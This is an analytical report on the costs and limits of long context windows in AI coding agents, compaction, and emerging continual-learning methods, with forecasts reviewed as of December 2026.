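Only 9.7% of the sessions went through compaction. The rate was 18.4% in Codex and 4.5% in Claude Code, a difference Zhu and colleagues attribute to Codex's shorter window. A window above a million tokens would therefore have helped at most 4.5% of the Claude Code sessions avoid compaction, and some of those probably hit the older 200,000-token limit. The developers build computer systems for research, so they may well use agents more heavily than most programmers.

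*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) followed one programmer who regularly filled the window. Over four months, the programmer had 59 conversations with Claude Code's main agent, and Claude Code compacted them 154 times. Nearly all of this happened before Anthropic made the million-token window generally available in March 2026.

| Data | Period | Input per request (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all uses | late 2025 | mean just over 6,000 |
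| OpenRouter, programming | 2025 | routinely over 20,000 |
| One heavy user of Claude Code | November 2025 to March 2026 | mean 82,000 |
| 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | September 2025 to June 2026 | median about 120,000, mean 154,000 |

The means for the two sets of agent data are total input divided by the number of calls. Older traces from cloud services, such as Splitwise and Mooncake, mostly record chats and other short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about agents. *CacheWise* (2026) found that requests in Claude Code build on one another over orders of magnitude more turns than in earlier data.

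### What a long agent session costs

The customer pays for the agent's whole history again with every call. In Epoch AI's example, 100,000 tokens of cached history add $0.05 to each call on Claude Opus 5, and 900,000 tokens add $0.45. Over 300 calls, the totals are $15 and $135.

A real history starts short and grows. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, a typical call added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. At 1,800 tokens per call, an agent that never compacts rereads

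1,800 × (1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ 900 × n² tokens

over n calls, so a session with twice as many calls costs four times as much to reread. With compaction, the history never exceeds a set limit, and the cost of a long session grows only in proportion to the number of calls. The table applies Opus 5's price of 50 cents per million cached tokens and assumes that each compaction leaves 20,000 tokens:

| Calls in the session | Compaction at 272,000 tokens | At 500,000 | At 900,000 | Never |
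|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 500 | $34 | $59 | $113 | $113 |
| 5,000 | $360 | $640 | $1,130 | $11,250 |

The last figure would require a window of 9 million tokens. The table leaves out new text, answers and the summaries themselves, which cost much less than the rereading in long sessions. It also leaves out the files an agent must reopen after a compaction.

The limit makes no difference in an ordinary session. Sessions in *TraceLab* averaged 84 calls, too few to reach even the lowest limit in the table. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the mean was $9.70. Rereading cached history accounted for 59.5% of the total cost, and the model's answers for only 11.2%.

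The longest sessions matter more to the companies that sell the models. One session in a hundred cost $178 or more, so the top 1% accounted for at least 18% of all spending. Longer windows could bring in a lot of money even if they appealed only to the customers who run these sessions.

Pauses make a long history even more expensive. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and a user who returns after that pays for the model to process the history again. At Opus 5's cache-write price of $6.25 per million tokens, this costs $0.63 for a history of 100,000 tokens and $5.63 for one of 900,000. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses happened while the agent was waiting for the user's next message. Because of such misses, the providers reprocessed 3.8 tokens for every new one.

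A long history can also cost the provider more than the price per token suggests. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens fully loaded servers could generate and converted the result to dollars at a rental price of $3.85 an hour per chip. Output cost 3.6 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000 for the open model GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6, and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

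### Compaction compared with a full history

Belcak and colleagues argue that agents don't need long windows. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks under different rules for what to keep in context. One rule kept every action and result in a single growing conversation. Another had the model compact its context often, usually keeping it to around 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. The tasks included fixing 500 real software bugs, working at a command line, answering questions from several Wikipedia articles and handling simulated customer requests.

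The models lost little or no accuracy with frequent compaction. Even under the strictest rule, which made them start again from a summary after at most one action, their performance on long software tasks didn't collapse.

However, these tasks suit compaction, because a programming agent that forgets a file's contents can open the file again. Zhu and colleagues also point out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, both of which Belcak and colleagues used, consist of single, narrowly defined requests. In a real project, a user may make dozens of such requests in one session, and a later request may depend on a decision the user made hours before.

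*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested the summaries more directly and got worse results. It took long agent runs that had succeeded, cut them off at an early, middle or late point, and replaced the history with a summary written by a model, to see whether the agent could still finish the task. The agent finished 68.5% of the time with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, and 56.7% of the time on average.

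Some of those failures were probably due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second try. The benchmark also limits how much the summary can keep and how many more actions the agent can take, so the agent has less opportunity to look things up again.

Everyday compaction must do less damage than this. In *TraceLab*, the Codex sessions that compacted at all did so an average of 4.2 times. If each compaction independently left a 68.5% chance of success, only about a fifth of those sessions would have succeeded, and the developers would have been very unlikely to keep them running.

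The quality of the summary affects how well a model performs. In *CompactionRL* (2026), switching to the best summarizer raised a model's score on the SWE-bench Verified software tasks from 49.0% to 55.5%. The paper's method trains the model on both its summaries and its work, and rewards both based on whether the whole task succeeds. *RECAP* (2026) also trains agents to compact, within a limit of 32,000 tokens.

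In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained from the start to work across several windows through compaction. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by Willison, that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in one task. Better training therefore improves compaction as well as long windows, and a company that wants its agents to work for days can invest in either.

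Compaction can lose more detail as histories get longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 120 billion weights and found that their summaries stayed about the same length however much text they summarized. A 5,000-token summary is 1/20 the length of a 100,000-token history, but only 1/180 the length of a 900,000-token one. The leading models may do better, and a developer can ask for a longer summary, but making it much longer would defeat its purpose.

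Keeping the full history is better when the details exist only in the conversation, or when nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. One customer in Anthropic's announcement of the million-token window described searching error logs, databases and source code for the cause of a fault. The search used more than 100,000 tokens, compaction then removed the details, and the agent ended up "debugging in circles." With a million tokens, the customer could do the whole investigation in one window. Companies choose such quotations to sell products, but *CompAct-Bench* measured the same problem.

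### Searching and delegating

An agent can also avoid filling its window by reading only parts of a long document. The developer stores the document as a file and gives the model a tool to search it and load selected passages. Belcak and colleagues included tasks of this kind, some with documents of a million tokens or more, and reported little loss there too. In their basic setup, though, the agent that kept its full history also received documents as files, so the comparison mainly shows that a model can answer well without keeping everything it has read in its window. It's weaker evidence that reading selected passages is as good as reading everything.

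Which method is cheaper depends on how many questions the user has and how much text each search loads. Suppose a company wants answers from 800,000 tokens of contracts, and a search loads 100,000 new tokens for each question. At Opus 5's prices, each question costs about $0.63 with the search. Loading all the contracts costs $5 for the first question and $0.40 for each later one, as long as the cache lasts, so its total cost is lower from the 21st question. If the search needs only 50,000 tokens per question, it costs $0.31 each time and is always cheaper.

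Searching works badly when the answer depends on most of the text, and it can't detect what has been left out. A lawyer who asks which standard clause is missing from a contract needs the model to check the whole contract. Models were poor at finding omissions even with everything in the window. In AbsenceBench, a June 2025 test that Willison describes, models compared a text with a copy from which parts had been removed. The best average score among the results he lists was 71.2%, and none of the listed models scored above 40% on changes to software. A longer window would have helped little with such work until models got better at it.

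Helper agents are the third substitute. The main agent gives a subtask to another agent, which has its own window, reads what it needs and returns a short report. If a helper reads 150,000 tokens of logs and returns a 2,000-token report, rereading the report over the main agent's next 200 calls costs a total of 20 cents, compared with $15 for rereading the logs.

The heavy user in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* had 567 helper sessions, almost ten for every conversation with the main agent. OpenAI (2026) now offers a trial version of the same arrangement for GPT-6.1 Sol, which can delegate work to helpers within a single request. Several helpers can together read far more than a million tokens. But each helper's report is a summary, and if one helper reads the cause of a fault and another reads its effect, both may miss the connection.

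### What the default windows show

Companies see how their customers use long inputs, so their default windows are indirect evidence of what most people need. For a long time, OpenAI kept the default window in Codex at about a quarter of the maximum. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that extra text in the window raises the cost, distracts the model and leads to unnecessary reasoning. Codex therefore loads tool descriptions only when it needs them, and cuts each tool result to 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit.

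Some customers still wanted longer context windows. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who posts as Tibo, explained how to set Codex to a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol because so many people had asked. He added that OpenAI had tuned the shorter default for performance and cost. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *1 Million Context to enable professional workloads*, one user called Codex crippled compared with Claude, while another could work without a longer window but said it would be great to have. Such threads attract the people who care most about context length, so they show that the demand exists but not how common it is.

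On October 12, 2026, OpenAI raised the default context length for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and its office product Work from 272,000 tokens to 500,000. Sottiaux said testing had shown that this length worked best for the vast majority of users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026) ("OpenAI announces that GPT-6.1 Sol's default context length rises from 272k to 500k"). He expected much less frequent compaction and better results on tasks that involve tracking many details, and said OpenAI would raise the default further. The maximum stayed at a million tokens. OpenAI also dropped its long-input surcharge for customers who use this model through a subscription.

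The sweet spot had nearly doubled within months, and a change in how much text people need probably can't explain that alone. A more likely reason is that long inputs had become cheaper or more useful. Epoch AI's timings also suggest this, since reading time grew less steeply with length for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. Still, OpenAI's new figure is only half of what the model accepts, so the company evidently thinks most users are better off not using the full million tokens.

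Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, gives all Claude 5 models a million tokens by default, with no surcharge for long inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, so their defaults probably differ because of their costs as well as their customers' needs. OpenAI wrote in July that demand was growing faster than its computing capacity, and a shorter default lets it serve more people with the same chips.

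Google's Gemini chat application may hold much less than its advertised million tokens. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints from paying customers in June. One estimated that the application kept only about 16,000 tokens of an ongoing conversation, or 25 to 30 messages, although it could read a very large file at the start. Others said that Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, provided the full length. Google had not responded when the article appeared, and users can't easily tell whether the application cut the conversation short or the model failed to use part of it. If the complaints are right, most people who chat with Gemini evidently don't need a million tokens in a conversation, or far more of them would have noticed.

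### Whether cheaper and better long inputs would raise demand

Usage data can't show how many tokens people would use if they had a larger context window. When a programmer splits a large job into parts that fit a million-token window, the records show several sessions below the limit. Pricing also gives people a reason to start new sessions instead of continuing long ones. OpenAI warns subscribers in *Codex Pricing* that long sessions use up "significantly more per message" of their allowance.

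Models' poor handling of long inputs used to limit demand even more than price did. Willison quotes Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, as saying in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused by more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Gauthier thought very large windows led programmers into trouble. Within a year and a half, the median call in *TraceLab* contained four times that many tokens. Models had become better at using long inputs, and agents had begun to fill the window with their own work.

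So far this growth has stayed below a million tokens. The median call in *TraceLab* would have to be about eight times longer to reach that length. A few very long sessions would benefit from a larger window sooner, and price matters most for those. In the 5,000-call example, a 9-million-token window costs about $10,000 more than compaction at 900,000 tokens, which is too much for nearly any programming job.

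Cached tokens could get cheaper. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI already charges 10 cents per million cached tokens on prompts of up to 272,000 tokens, a fifth of Opus 5's price. If that rate applied at every length, the same session would cost $2,250 without compaction and about $230 with it. Keeping the full history would still cost about ten times as much, but a company might pay the extra $2,000 or so for a weeks-long project that one forgotten requirement could ruin.

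## Whether continual learning will replace longer windows

In continual learning, a model gains lasting knowledge or skills after its release. A model that could store what it learned from months of work in its weights wouldn't need a window long enough to hold all that work. No leading model appears to do this for individual customers yet, and the research methods that come closest lose exact details that a window keeps. If these methods succeed, models will probably use them to store older history and keep recent work in the window.

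Epoch AI uses "continual learning" to mean any lasting ability to act on new information, even if the information just stays in a very long window. Others count only changes to the model's weights. A long enough window is therefore a form of continual learning under Epoch AI's definition, but a substitute for it under the narrower one.

### Three views of how a model could learn a job

Amodei expects long windows to do much of what continual learning would do. In the interview with Patel, he described in-context learning as similar to how people learn in a new job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived. He gave the example of a programming agent that reads a company's code into its window and learns in one session what might take a new employee six months.

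Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a programmer needs to know. His video editors spend months learning what the audience likes, and nobody writes that down.

Epoch AI accepts that a text summary loses some of this unwritten knowledge, but thinks much longer windows could make up for the loss. A model could use its idle time to work through recent experience, connect it with older material and rewrite its own context. It could also keep a trained KV cache instead of a summary. A trained cache goes beyond a longer window, because the model would be reading a learned memory instead of the original text.

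Patel belongs to the second camp, which thinks lasting skill has to go into the weights. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he listed the lack of continual learning first among the reasons companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

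In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues against written notes with a thought experiment. A student tries the saxophone once and writes notes for the next student, who has never played, and so on down a long line. Patel thinks no set of notes would let the last student play well on the first attempt.

The argument against long windows is about storage. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares the space a token takes in the cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the space it takes in the weights. The cache uses 320 kilobytes per token. Meta trained the model's 70 billion weights, of 16 bits each, on 15 trillion tokens:

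70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space. That ratio depends heavily on an old cache design, and would be about 95,000 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cache uses 890 bytes per token. The comparison is also imperfect because the cache keeps nearly every detail of the text, while training keeps mostly what recurs. Still, even a factor of 95,000 explains why people keep trying to move knowledge from the cache into the weights.

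Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin have built their company, Engram, on the same view. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training a separate set of added weights for each team, so that the model knows the team's projects and habits without looking them up. Lin mainly argues that search finds only what someone thinks to search for. An employee who hears about a new project, by contrast, may remember a related one that nobody asked about.

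Biderman says this can cut the number of tokens a model uses by a factor of 100. Engram, which sells the method, gave no measurements in the interview. Biderman's figure of about 80 gigabytes for the cache of a single Wikipedia article is clearly too high. At Llama's 320 kilobytes per token, 80 gigabytes would hold 250,000 tokens, while a 40-kilobyte article has only about 10,000 and needs roughly 3 gigabytes.

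The third view is that written notes will be enough. Coding agents already read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and chat products keep a profile of each user. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to how people who can't form new memories rely on diaries and notebooks.

Such notes take up little room. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens of notes each working day would take 200 working days to fill a 200,000-token share of its window, and longer if it moves details into files that it opens only when needed. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel that people had barely begun building good tools around the models. Transformer reports that Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both think models can transform the economy without continual learning.

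There is a little evidence on how well the simple approaches work. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences, in which earlier tasks reveal something useful for later ones, such as how a codebase is laid out. It measures each system's average reward and its gain from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first of 12 systems by just keeping the earlier tasks in its window, with a reward of 0.196 and a gain of 0.241. The same model inside Claude Code had an equal gain but a slightly lower reward, and cost $38.60 instead of $30.43.

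Three of the top four systems used only the context window. That gives Amodei some support, but the rewards are low, and several newer generations of models have come out since. The sequences also fit in the window and are far shorter than a job, so they don't test the disputed question of whether a model can learn from experience too long for its window.

### How many tokens a job takes

Estimates of the tokens in a job differ so much because they count different things. The lowest counts only text. One Epoch AI estimate adds a worker's thoughts, assuming that people think at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, for six hours a day. Epoch AI's other estimate counts screenshots. Patel gave no calculation for the figure of 100 million tokens a month.

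The table converts all four to a six-month stretch of 125 eight-hour working days, roughly the time Patel says an employee needs to become really useful:

| What the estimate counts | Tokens per working day | Tokens in six months | How long a million tokens last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30,000 | 3.8 million | 33 days |
| Reading and thinking | 100,000 | 12.5 million | 10 days |
| Patel's month of work | 4.8 million | 600 million | 1.7 hours |
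| Two screenshots a second | 14.4 million | 1.8 billion | 33 minutes |

The highest figure is almost 500 times the lowest. Patel says elsewhere that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, which would put the six months at 1 billion, close to the screenshot estimate. But most screens don't change twice a second, and one screenshot every ten seconds would need a twentieth as many tokens, or 90 million.

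For jobs done mainly in text, windows only 4 to 13 times as long as today's would hold half a year of work. SubQ Savant's window of 4 million tokens already covers the lowest estimate. Jobs that depend on what is on the screen need a window 90 times as long as today's, even with the more compact recording, and weight updates would save the most on these jobs.

These estimates measure what a worker sees, but a worker forgets nearly all of it. An editor who has learned an audience's tastes can't remember every detail of six months of footage. A model would probably need to retain much less than any figure in the table to do the job, but nobody knows in advance which parts matter.

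### Training on the text while reading it

The best-documented method for moving context into weights is test-time training, in which a model keeps training while it reads a customer's text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called TTT-E2E, the NVIDIA method behind the January 2026 forecast that a basic solution to long context might arrive this year.

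The model has only sliding-window attention, so it can look directly at just the last 8,000 tokens. It handles a long text in these steps:

1. It reads the next 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from the text before it, as in ordinary training.
2. It measures how wrong the predictions were.
3. It changes some of its weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the predictions better.
4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights, and repeats this to the end of the text.

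In symbols, each update is

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the prediction error

where the gradient shows how the error responds to a small change in each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Text that has left the attention window can then affect the answer only through the changed weights.

In a small experiment with attention removed, an ordinary model trained this way did only slightly better than one that learned nothing while reading. Tandon and colleagues therefore prepare the model during its original training. They run the four steps on each practice text, measure the error along the way, and adjust the starting weights to reduce that error. The model learns starting weights that a few small updates can improve substantially. With that preparation, the small model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

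The method updates only the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and only those in the last quarter of the network. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to make good use of longer texts. Updating six was enough, and updating 12 was hardly better.

In the main experiment, a model with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens, had a lower average prediction error than a full-attention model at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. The advantage didn't shrink as texts got longer. Two rival designs with fixed-size memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind full attention as the length grew.

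The method's average advantage over full attention came mostly from tokens early in each text. Near the end, where the models had the most past text to draw on, the two were almost level. Nearly matching full attention there is still impressive for a method that never rereads the text, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses distant text better.

The model runs 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports that it runs 35 times as fast at 2 million. Tandon and colleagues tested prediction only up to 128,000 tokens, so the larger figure doesn't show how well the method works at 2 million. The comparison is with full attention in every layer, which some leading models have probably abandoned. The advantage over sparse attention would be smaller.

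Training takes longer, with the preparatory stage running 3.4 times slower than standard training at 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA hopes to speed it up with better software, or by starting from an ordinary model that has already finished its main training.

### What test-time training forgets

TTT-E2E is very bad at exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long text and asked for it at the end:

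| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Share of the text in the 8,000-token attention window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. The model evidently found the key when it was in the last 8,000 tokens and hardly ever otherwise, so the weight updates contributed almost nothing. A model with the same attention window and no test-time training scored 7% at 128,000 tokens. On a harder version with a long random identifier, full attention dropped to 64% at that length, while TTT-E2E scored only 3%.

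This fits how the method learns. A random key doesn't help the model predict the text that follows it, so training on prediction does little to store it in the weights. Names, style and the general subject do help, so the weights retain them. That might be enough for a customer who wants the gist of a long correspondence, but it would not be enough for one who needs the sum agreed in a letter from March.

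NVIDIA answers that people also keep the gist in their heads and look up details in a notepad, and that a model could likewise combine test-time training with a search tool. This is reasonable, but the model would then have the weakness of search that Lin describes.

It is also unclear whether this counts as continual learning. Tandon and colleagues call it that, and the weights do change. But if the provider discards the changed weights when the conversation ends, the customer gets a compressed context window and no lasting learning. To make the learning last, the provider has to keep a set of changed weights for each customer, which causes other problems.

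### Learned caches and memory modules

A learned cache is a small set of keys and values trained on a document while the model's weights stay fixed. *Cartridges* (2025) does this through "self-study," in which the model writes its own practice questions about the document. Some require a name, date or number that appears only there, and others require combining a fact from the document with something the model already knows. Training then adjusts the cache until the model answers from it about as well as it would with the whole document in its window. The provider loads the cache whenever a customer asks about the document.

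What the cache retains depends on the practice questions. Unlike TTT-E2E, the method can target exact facts directly, though it may miss details that no question covered. Training takes far more computing than reading the document once, so it is worthwhile only for material that many people consult, such as a company handbook or a large codebase. Engram is working on the same problem, and Biderman hopes to make caches 1,000 times smaller.

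Google's Titans design puts the memory in a small neural network that runs beside the main model. The network M practices predicting a value v from its key k, and the error is

error = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each stretch of text, the system changes M's weights to reduce this error, while the main model's weights stay frozen. Surprising text produces a larger error and therefore a larger change, and gradual decay clears out old material. To retrieve earlier information, the model sends a query through M and gets back an approximation of what M stored. In one version, the model then attends to this approximation alongside the recent text.

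TTT-E2E grew out of similar designs. Tandon and colleagues found that models did better when they learned during reading by predicting the next token than by matching keys to values. In models with 760 million weights, prediction error was 2.827 with no learning during reading, 2.818 with key-value matching and 2.805 with TTT-E2E.

Nested learning, from the same Google group, updates different parts of a model at different speeds. Its test model, Hope, has a chain of feed-forward blocks. Some blocks change after a short stretch of text and others only after a long one, so new material can't immediately overwrite what the slower blocks hold.

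In the most telling experiment, Google researchers taught a model two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a standard model lost most of the first language when it learned the second. A version with memory that updated at three speeds did nearly as well on the first language as if it had studied nothing else. The researchers built this version from an existing Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights by replacing its feed-forward layers.

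Both designs also scored above 90% on BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine simple facts scattered through a long text. Titans did so at a million tokens and Hope at 10 million. Those lengths are long for such small models, but both had special training for the test. Standard attention still beat Hope at finding planted sentences, so Hope shares the main weakness of TTT-E2E.

The other doubt is whether these designs will work in larger models. The largest Titans model in the paper had 760 million weights, and the largest full Hope model had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that nested learning wasn't a breakthrough and probably only made the model "forget a little bit less." Nested learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it would be enough.

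### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

The methods above learn from text as it arrives. Patel is more interested in transferring what a model has learned by the end of a long session into its weights. This is difficult because training the weights takes many examples, while a model can pick up a correction in its window from one. A day's work may provide far too few examples for ordinary training, even if a person could learn plenty from it.

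One proposed solution, on-policy self-distillation, uses the window to teach the weights:

1. The model works with a user for a long session and adapts to the user's corrections in its window.
2. A fresh copy, without that history, attempts similar work.
3. For each token the fresh copy writes, the experienced copy gives the probabilities it would have assigned.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the fresh copy's probabilities move toward those of the experienced one.

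Nobody has to define success in advance, and the training gets a signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. The fresh copy only has to act as if it had been there, without memorizing the transcript, which would be a poor way to learn a job. But the experienced copy can't give much useful advice once the fresh copy has made a serious mistake and gone off course. Patel thinks having the experienced copy rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward could fix this.

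Such an update should change as few weights as possible. Patel says reinforcement learning tends to do this by itself, which makes it less likely to damage the model's existing knowledge. Engram and others add small sets of new weights, called adapters, and leave the original ones frozen. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn it into a motorcycle manual, however many were added.

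Researchers are still exploring which weights to change. Stephen Downes's commentary on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues describes a model that adjusts its own weights (Downes (2026), *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). Fan and colleagues gave the model a deliberately damaged version of itself, and it had to work out which of 27 billion weights to repair. Larger models did better. Downes thinks the paper could mark a turning point. But repairing known damage is easier to check than learning an unfamiliar job, because the result can be compared with the undamaged original.

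Patel also has a more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming. The model would build simulations of a user's work and practice in them overnight. A game-playing program called EfficientZero did something similar, playing dozens of imagined games for each step of a real one. After two hours of play, it could probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game, but an office is much harder to simulate.

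### Forgetting and the cost of separate weights

When a model trains on something new, it can abruptly lose what it learned earlier. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years, and Transformer cites some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. Developers reduce it by mixing old material into the new training data. This is practical for a developer with its own data, but harder when a model learns from each customer every night.

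Each method in this section offers some protection against forgetting. TTT-E2E adds a fixed second feed-forward layer to every block it updates, to preserve general knowledge. Titans and adapters leave the main weights frozen, and nested learning slows down some of the updates. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" with the continual backprop algorithm. No one has yet demonstrated such a cure in a leading language model over months of use. The longest tests of these methods cover one text or a few tasks in a row.

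The cost of serving may be a bigger obstacle for ordinary users. If every customer has different weights, the chips have to read each set separately instead of reading one set for a whole batch of customers. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully, and that one person with a private copy might cost over 100 times as much to serve. A large company could fill such a batch with requests from its own employees and agents, so it could afford private weights long before an individual could.

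Updating only part of the model helps, though less than one might expect. In the TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, the updated part had 88 million, or 12%. If a model with 100 billion weights needed the same share, at 2 bytes each, every customer would need

100 billion × 0.116 × 2 bytes ≈ 23 gigabytes

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could store 26 million tokens of ordinary cache in that space. By the text-based estimates above, that is enough to hold a year or more of work with the details intact. Test-time training would then save memory only for longer histories, although it would still save the time needed to search or reread them. The 12% comes from one small model, and a larger one may need a smaller share.

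Adapters are much smaller. Transformer puts a typical one at the size of a short phone video, and a provider can keep the main weights shared while it swaps adapters in and out. But a small adapter can't hold much. It also works with only one version of one model, so the customer has to train a new adapter when a new model comes out, whereas text notes work with any model that can read them.

### What had been deployed by December 2026

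Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, is the clearest example of a product that learns from use. Patel reports that it learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns only which edits people accept, and all users share the result. In June 2026, Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users.

Engram comes closer to this. It says it is working with the software companies Notion, Microsoft and Harvey on models for individual teams, mostly built on open models because it needs access to the weights. The founders gave no figures on how many people use them. Lin said everyone was still waiting for the first convincing demonstration, an AI intern that gets better as people teach it. Google's cloud service already lets customers train adapters for Gemini, but customers must set up a training job to do so, because the adapters don't learn from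 daily use.

Safety is another reason for developers to hold back. They test a model before release on the assumption that its weights will stay the same. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January that those tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning. Patel adds that if one shared model learns from all users, someone could deliberately teach it something harmful.

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
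|---|---|---|
| Patel: no solution within the next few years | June 2025 | Holding |
| Sholto Douglas: solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | by January 2026 | Almost certainly wrong if weights must change; otherwise too vague to score |
| Amodei: a good chance of a solution within one or two years | February 2026 | Open until February 2028 |
| Patel: models improve mainly through use by the end of 2027 | June 2026 | Open |

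Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest of these forecasts. Transformer quotes it without a probability or a definition of "satisfying", so it can't be given a Brier score. If the forecast means that a leading model will learn a customer's work by lastingly changing its weights, it has less than four weeks left to come true, and there is no sign that it will. In August, Patel still treated such learning as a future development, and in late November, Downes said that weights are normally frozen after training.

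Douglas's forecast is easier to defend under Epoch AI's broader definition. Agents now carry notes from one session to the next, and models use a million tokens of context far more reliably than they did a year ago. But agents also kept notes before 2026, so the broader definition makes the forecast almost automatically true. Amodei, who runs the company Douglas works for, was also still describing continual learning as unsolved in February. Patel's June 2025 forecast has held up better so far, although Patel has since become more optimistic, and the scenario for the end of 2027 is hard to reconcile with that forecast.

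### How windows and weights could share the work

Weights can combine lessons from many users, which a window can't do because it belongs to one conversation. What the model learns in that conversation disappears unless someone saves it. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving customers, from which the model currently learns nothing. That gives developers a strong motive to work on weight updates even if long windows become cheap.

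Context windows still have advantages over continual learning. They hold exact wording, a model can work from a single example in them, and their contents don't affect other users. A user can also correct them by deleting a line. These advantages are hard to give up in law, accounting or programming, where one wrong figure can spoil the result. Biderman, whose company sells continual learning, says some knowledge will always stay outside the model's weights and that nobody has worked out how to decide which.

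Self-distillation also depends on good context windows, because the experienced copy can pass on only what it learned in context. In Patel's scenario for the end of 2027, an AI works beside someone for a week, the person approves the result, and the model absorbs the lessons into its weights. At Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 tokens a day, a five-day week is half a million tokens, which today's leading models can hold, but a week of screenshots at two a second would be 72 million tokens.

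Weekly transfer of this kind would remove most of the reason to keep six months of history in a window. Demand for windows of hundreds of millions or billions of tokens would then fall, while windows long enough for one stretch of work would become more valuable. Companies already sell windows of roughly that length for text. Work on a screen would need windows many times longer than those, unless the model recorded the screen less often or the transfer happened every hour.
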